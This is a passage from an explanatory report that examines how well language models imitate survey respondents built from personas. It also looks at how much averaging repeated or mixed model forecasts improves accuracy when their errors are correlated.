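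Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how far real models go in this direction. They took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a persona from 31 of each person's answers. These covered the person's country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 personal values, such as the importance of following rules. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered as each person 15 other survey questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. Each question had its own conversation, so the models could not see their earlier answers.

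For each question, Suchecki and Florès used a regression to find *R*², the share of the variance in the answers that the 31 attributes can predict. A high *R*² could simply mean that the answers hardly vary, so they put the result on a human scale:

absolute explained variance = *R*² × (variance of synthetic answers / variance of human answers)

In the example of the two policies, this would be 4% for real people and 100% for the model. The actual results, averaged over the 15 questions and with the variance of human answers set to 1, were:

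| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The persona produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. On the question of whether children should learn obedience, the variation explained by the persona was larger than the total variation in real people's answers. GPT-5-mini's answers to that question depended mostly on how much the person described valued following rules.

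Human answers also reflect mistakes and passing moods, which no persona could predict. Suchecki and Florès calculated that this noise could account for the whole gap for GPT-5-mini on a typical question only if it made up more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers.

Running the same persona again doesn't restore the missing variety. GPT-5-mini answered the questions three times as each of 1,000 personas, and any two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 70.5% of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098, which is 12% of the 0.808 variance in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain.

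The spread of a synthetic sample also depends on how much detail the researcher includes in the personas. When Suchecki and Florès hid the three most influential attributes for each question, the variance of GPT-5-mini's answers fell by about 30%, and by about 80% for life satisfaction. Real people's answers don't change because a researcher knows less about them.

The synthetic answers had correlations of only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the people they were built from, while a regression fitted to human answers reached 0.44 using the same attributes. This is a serious weakness in a "digital twin", a synthetic respondent meant to stand in for one particular person. A low correlation is not in itself a fault in a sample, because two real people with identical profiles would have a correlation of only about 0.19 if the attributes predict no more than the regression found.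 The synthetic respondents fail as a sample because they vary too little around the typical answer for a profile and their typical answers are often wrong.

### Averages, spread and links between answers

A synthetic sample can match a population's average, its spread or the correlations between its answers, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others. In this study even the averages were often wrong. On a typical question, Gemini's average was 0.44 standard deviations from the human average, and GPT-5-mini's was 0.50. When asked about politics, 33% of people said they were "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's.

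To measure the links, Suchecki and Florès calculated an effective number of dimensions. For 15 questions, their formula is equivalent to

15 / (1 + 14 × average squared correlation between two questions)

The result is 15 if no two questions are correlated and 1 if all of them are perfectly correlated. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These figures correspond to a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Anyone using the synthetic data to study how religion relates to trust, for example, would probably find an exaggerated link.

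Some studies of synthetic samples report much better results. Argyle and colleagues (2023), whose work *AI-generated survey data* describes, had GPT-3 imitate US voters in three presidential elections. Its vote choices correlated with those of real voters at 0.90 to 0.94, and it closely reproduced the links between answers. Maier and colleagues (2025), whose work Suchecki and Florès review, had models write free-text reactions to 57 personal-care products and converted these into ratings. The ratings had a realistic spread and reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as well as a repeat survey would have.

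Voting may be an easy subject for models because party loyalty predicts so much of it. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that their twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Models may do better on familiar questions because their training text contains so many polls about them. The firm that published the report sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. However, Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, and his study is also critical.

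Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that does not sell synthetic samples, tested digital twins in 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they tended to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers nearly universal, as also happened in the example of the two policies.

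More information about each person may not make twins much more accurate. In 19 studies by Peng and colleagues (2026), twins built from more than 500 of a person's answers had an accuracy of 0.748, against 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of answers and found that six models covered the range of real people less well than a crude method that drew each answer separately at random, using the real overall percentages.

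The evidence in favour of using language models as respondents comes mostly from rankings, averages and well-studied subjects, and the evidence against it mostly from individuals, the spread of answers and new questions. So a company could reasonably use a synthetic sample to choose which of ten product ideas to test on people. A synthetic sample would be a bad way to find out how divided the public is, because the models tend to leave out the disagreement within each group.

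### How many forecasts are a hundred runs worth?

When the answers are forecasts, researchers average repeated runs in the hope that their errors will cancel. Suppose that *n* forecasts have errors that average zero over many questions, that each error has variance *σ*², and that any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the mean forecast's error is then

*σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

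With independent errors, it would be *σ*²/*n*. The *n* correlated forecasts are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 runs with *r* = 0.8, this is 100/80.2, or about 1.25. More runs would hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Correlation of errors | 2 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Unlimited |
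|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Clones can have correlated errors even when no run influences another. Suppose a model's runs vary independently on each question around a figure that is 20 points too high on one question and 20 points too low on the next. Across questions, when one run is too high, the others usually are too. Averaging removes the variation between runs but leaves the 20-point error.

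In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the correlation between two runs of the same model was typically 0.906, so 30 runs carried only as much information as 1.10 independent estimates. Averaging 30 runs reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the errors had been centred on zero for every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Similarly, people who had practised estimating numbers of asterisks gained almost nothing from averaging their own repeated guesses. When the model runs could see one another's answers and revise their own, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error was almost unchanged.

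Figures for other tasks are similar. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast real events, which improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. The ratio of these scores is 1.07, so by the same reasoning the ten runs were equivalent to about 1.07 independent forecasts. Averaging improved coherence much more. A forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and averaging reduced the squared error on this test by 76%. The error would have fallen by 90% if the inconsistency had been purely random, so most of the inconsistency was probably random.

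If half of a model's runs return 20% and half return 80%, each run had the same chance of producing either number, so the split doesn't reflect two groups with different views, the way it would among people.

### Averaging different models

Different models should share fewer errors than runs of one model. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. At a correlation of 0.591, 30 answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of only one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models were fairly small, so larger ones may behave differently.

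Larger models' errors can also be highly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three were worth about 1.18 independent forecasters.

That conclusion may be too strong, because part of the correlation comes from chance in the events themselves. If two forecasters both say 50% for every flip of a fair coin, their errors are identical on every flip, so *r* is 1, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the human figures come from earlier research. A fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions. The models were still less accurate than the Metaculus community, with Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183, compared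 with 0.084 for the community.

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues raised early hopes for crowds of models by finding that the median forecast of twelve models, a "silicon crowd", was about as accurate as a tournament crowd of some 900 people. A crowd of 900 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 is only about as accurate as five independent forecasters, which makes the result less surprising.

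Results from 2026 are mixed. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models forecast 104 football matches. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and the mean forecast improved on the average model's score by only 0.0047. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean of four models scored 0.219, about the same as the best single model (0.217). A prediction market did better, at 0.176, and mixing the models' forecasts into the market price made that score slightly worse. An average that matches the best model is still useful, because nobody knows in advance which model that will be.

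*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best team had two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best team without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed more from the others, and a linear pool of similarly accurate members gains more when they disagree more. The best team's advantage is probably exaggerated, because it was chosen from 101 teams using the same 113 questions on which it was scored.

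In a larger comparison, the results also depended heavily on which models were combined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* formed 1,121 pairs of models from 16 groups, leaving out the most accurate model in each group. When the researchers fitted the weights to separate questions, at least one pair matched or beat the omitted model in 11 groups. But this counts the best pair in each group, chosen after the results were known. Of all the pairs, 28% matched or beat the omitted model when the weights were fitted, and only 6% did so with a simple average. Larger teams added little. At least one team of three succeeded in 12 groups, and at least one team of four or five did so in 11.
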